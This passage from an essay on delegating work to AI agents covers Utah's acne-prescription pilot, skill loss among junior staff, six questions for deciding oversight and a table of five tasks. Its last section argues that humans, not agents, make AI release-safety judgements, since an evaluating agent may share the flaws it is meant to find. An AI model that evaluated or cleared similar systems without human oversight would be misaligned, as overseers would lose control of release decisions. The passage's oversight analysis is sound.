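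The 95% target is less demanding than it looks, because if physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could still be as low as about 89%. The target also counts all disagreements equally, whether the physician would have chosen a different but equally good cream or the patient should have seen a doctor. Utah handles this better in the renewal pilot, where each disagreement gets a further review and a risk score.

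Some mistakes take too long to appear. Acne creams often need two or three months to work, but the first stage can end after four weeks, when a useless prescription would still look fine.

The first-stage check may also miss wrong refusals. As the company describes it, the check covers prescriptions, so if the system wrongly turns a patient away, her case might not be reviewed. She may then go to a dermatologist or give up.

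In the final stage, most individual mistakes go unseen. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a one-in-three chance of including none of them. That is probably acceptable for mild acne, because the harm is small and patients can message a physician at any time. The same sampling schedule would be reckless for a drug that can damage the liver without symptoms.

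Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot, the kind of arrangement Mitchell and colleagues advise against. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the renewal pilot's first results also came from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since started an independent review. Utah should start an independent review of the acne pilot too, before the third stage begins.

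### Losing the people who can check

Releasing a task can be right for each company and still leave everyone with fewer people who are able to check the work. Junior staff usually learn by doing routine tasks, which are the easiest to give to agents. Catalini and colleagues call the result the "missing junior loop" and describe it with an equation:

growth in expertise = δ × education^γ × (practice + σ × simulated practice)^(1 − γ) − d × expertise

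Here δ is how fast people learn, γ is how much theory matters compared with practice, σ is how realistic the simulations are (from 0 to 1), and d is how fast expertise fades. The formula multiplies education by practice, so someone with no practice at all gains no expertise, however long she studies.

Suppose γ is 0.3, and junior accountants go from ten hours of real practice a week to one. They would then build expertise at only 20% of the old rate. To make up for this with education alone, they would need about 215 times as much education. Nine hours a week in a simulator with a realism of 0.5 would bring them back to 66% of the old rate.

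Those numbers are invented, and Catalini and colleagues assume the exact shape of the curve rather than measure it. They cite falling demand for entry-level workers in jobs exposed to AI, but that doesn't show that expertise is declining. The worry is still reasonable. A company that stops training juniors saves money now and can hope to hire experts trained elsewhere, but this fails if every company does it.

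They also describe a "codifier's curse". Each time an expert corrects an agent, she creates data that developers can use to automate her work. That may be fine if the agent learns what she knows, but it is dangerous if the agent learns only to avoid the mistakes she notices.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that a delegation system should occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to AI, so that people keep their skills. For juniors, the system would pick tasks slightly beyond their current ability and gradually withdraw the AI's help. Experts might have to write down their reasons, or list what could go wrong, before they approve something.

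Reserving some cases for practice needn't cost much. In the earlier example with a 90% check, the company saved $250 for each case it delegated. If it handles 1,000 cases a month and gives 50 of them to employees for practice, it loses $12,500 of a possible $250,000 in savings. It could also have the agent do the same 50 cases separately and compare the answers, so that the practice also serves as an audit.

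Tomašev and colleagues offer the idea tentatively, and nobody has shown how much practice is enough. The practice should include some of the easily checked tasks that would go to agents under the simple rule.

### Six questions, in order

A company deciding whether to reserve a task can work through these questions. The early ones often make the later ones easier.

1. **What would reveal a mistake, and when?** The answer should name a particular event, such as a failed test or a patient's complaint. "Someone would notice" isn't an answer.
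2. **Can anyone still undo the harm at that point?** If so, a late discovery may be good enough. If not, the company should first see whether it can delay the action or make it reversible.
3. **Can the company build a check for less than the expected loss it would prevent?** If a mistake costs $50,000 and the agent errs in 4% of cases, a check that catches 90% of mistakes prevents $1,800 of loss per case. It is worth having if it costs less than that.
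4. **What does a blind audit show about the human and the agent?** Both should do the same cases, and experts should judge the results without knowing who did which. The sample has to include cases that nobody flagged. If experts can't tell right from wrong, the audit can't settle the matter, and the company should admit that it doesn't know either error rate.
5. **Who answers for the result?** This should be someone with the power to stop the work, change it or pay for the damage.
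6. **Which form fits?** If mistakes appear early and are easy to undo, a human can set the standard and accept the result. If individual mistakes are tolerable but a high rate isn't, auditing a sample is usually enough. If only a few steps could do permanent harm, a human should approve those steps and no others. If the human sees things that the agent misses, she should form her own view and then read the advice. If the harm would be permanent and nobody can measure the agent's error rate, a human should make the whole decision.

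The company should write down what would lead it to loosen the arrangement or tighten it again. Otherwise the arrangement tends to drift towards whatever takes the least effort.

### Five tasks

| Task | What reveals a mistake, and when | Can anyone undo the harm? | Form that fits now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porting a program | Tests within minutes, users within days | Usually, by returning to the old version | Human sets the standard and accepts the result |
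| Prescribing an acne cream | Side effects within days or weeks, lack of benefit after months | Usually, by changing the treatment | Human approves each prescription, then audits a sample |
| Clearing a screening mammogram | A tumour, perhaps a year or two later | Often only in part | Human decides, with AI advice after her own reading |
| Rejecting a job applicant | Nothing, unless someone interviews her anyway | Only while the job is open | Human sets the criteria and audits rejections |
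| Judging whether a new AI system is safe to release | Perhaps only the damage itself | Perhaps not | Human makes the final decision |

**The program port** is the easiest case. There is little reason to reserve the translation itself, because the new program can be checked against the old one, and that comparison also serves as the blind audit. The project's owner should answer for the result, as Sumner did with Bun. People should decide whether the tests cover what matters, and should personally approve any step that could destroy users' data, since returning to the old version wouldn't restore it.

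Utah's approach suits **the acne prescription**, with some changes. To audit the system, physicians should examine some patients in person, including some the system turned away, and choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice. If independent physicians find few serious mistakes, the state can let the AI handle mild cases, subject to sample checks, and keep severe acne with doctors. After an update, the system should return to an earlier stage, at least briefly.

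**The negative screening result** is a harder case because missed cancers come to light late. A second reading is an affordable check, and a programme can also test people and AI on a mix of old mammograms without revealing which women later developed cancer. The Swedish trial supports letting AI decide whether one or two radiologists read an image. It doesn't support removing radiologists entirely, because at least one read every mammogram. The radiologist should record her own reading before she sees the AI's, and the screening programme should be accountable for the whole arrangement. A programme could release the lowest-risk images to AI alone if a large trial of that arrangement found no increase in interval cancers.

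In the case of **the rejected applicant**, reserving the task can achieve very little, because a recruiter who skims 2,000 CVs gets no more feedback about her rejections than an agent does. The company would learn more by letting an agent do the first sort and interviewing 50 randomly chosen applicants from those the agent rejected, without telling the interviewers which applicants had been rejected. If none of the 50 is worth hiring, the share of good applicants among the rejections is probably below 6%. This takes about 50 hours of interviews, which is worthwhile for a firm that hires constantly but perhaps not for one that hires twice a year. The company should test its recruiters' rejections the same way before deciding whether the agent or the recruiters do better. A named manager should be able to reopen a rejection. In the EU, the rules on high-risk systems may require closer oversight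 than an audit.

**The safety assessment** does worst on almost every question. The company should try the hidden-error test that the Security Institute's researchers suggest on both people and agents, though it covers only flaws somebody thought to hide. Agents can run the experiments and look for weaknesses in the argument, but senior people who can delay the release should make the final judgement and be accountable for it.

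There are two reasons to have a human decide whether an AI system is safe to release, even though nobody knows whether humans are good at it. An agent built on a similar model may share the flaws it is supposed to find, and a company that hands this decision to an agent may not be able to take it back. If the people responsible can't tell whether the system is safe either, the company should postpone the release.
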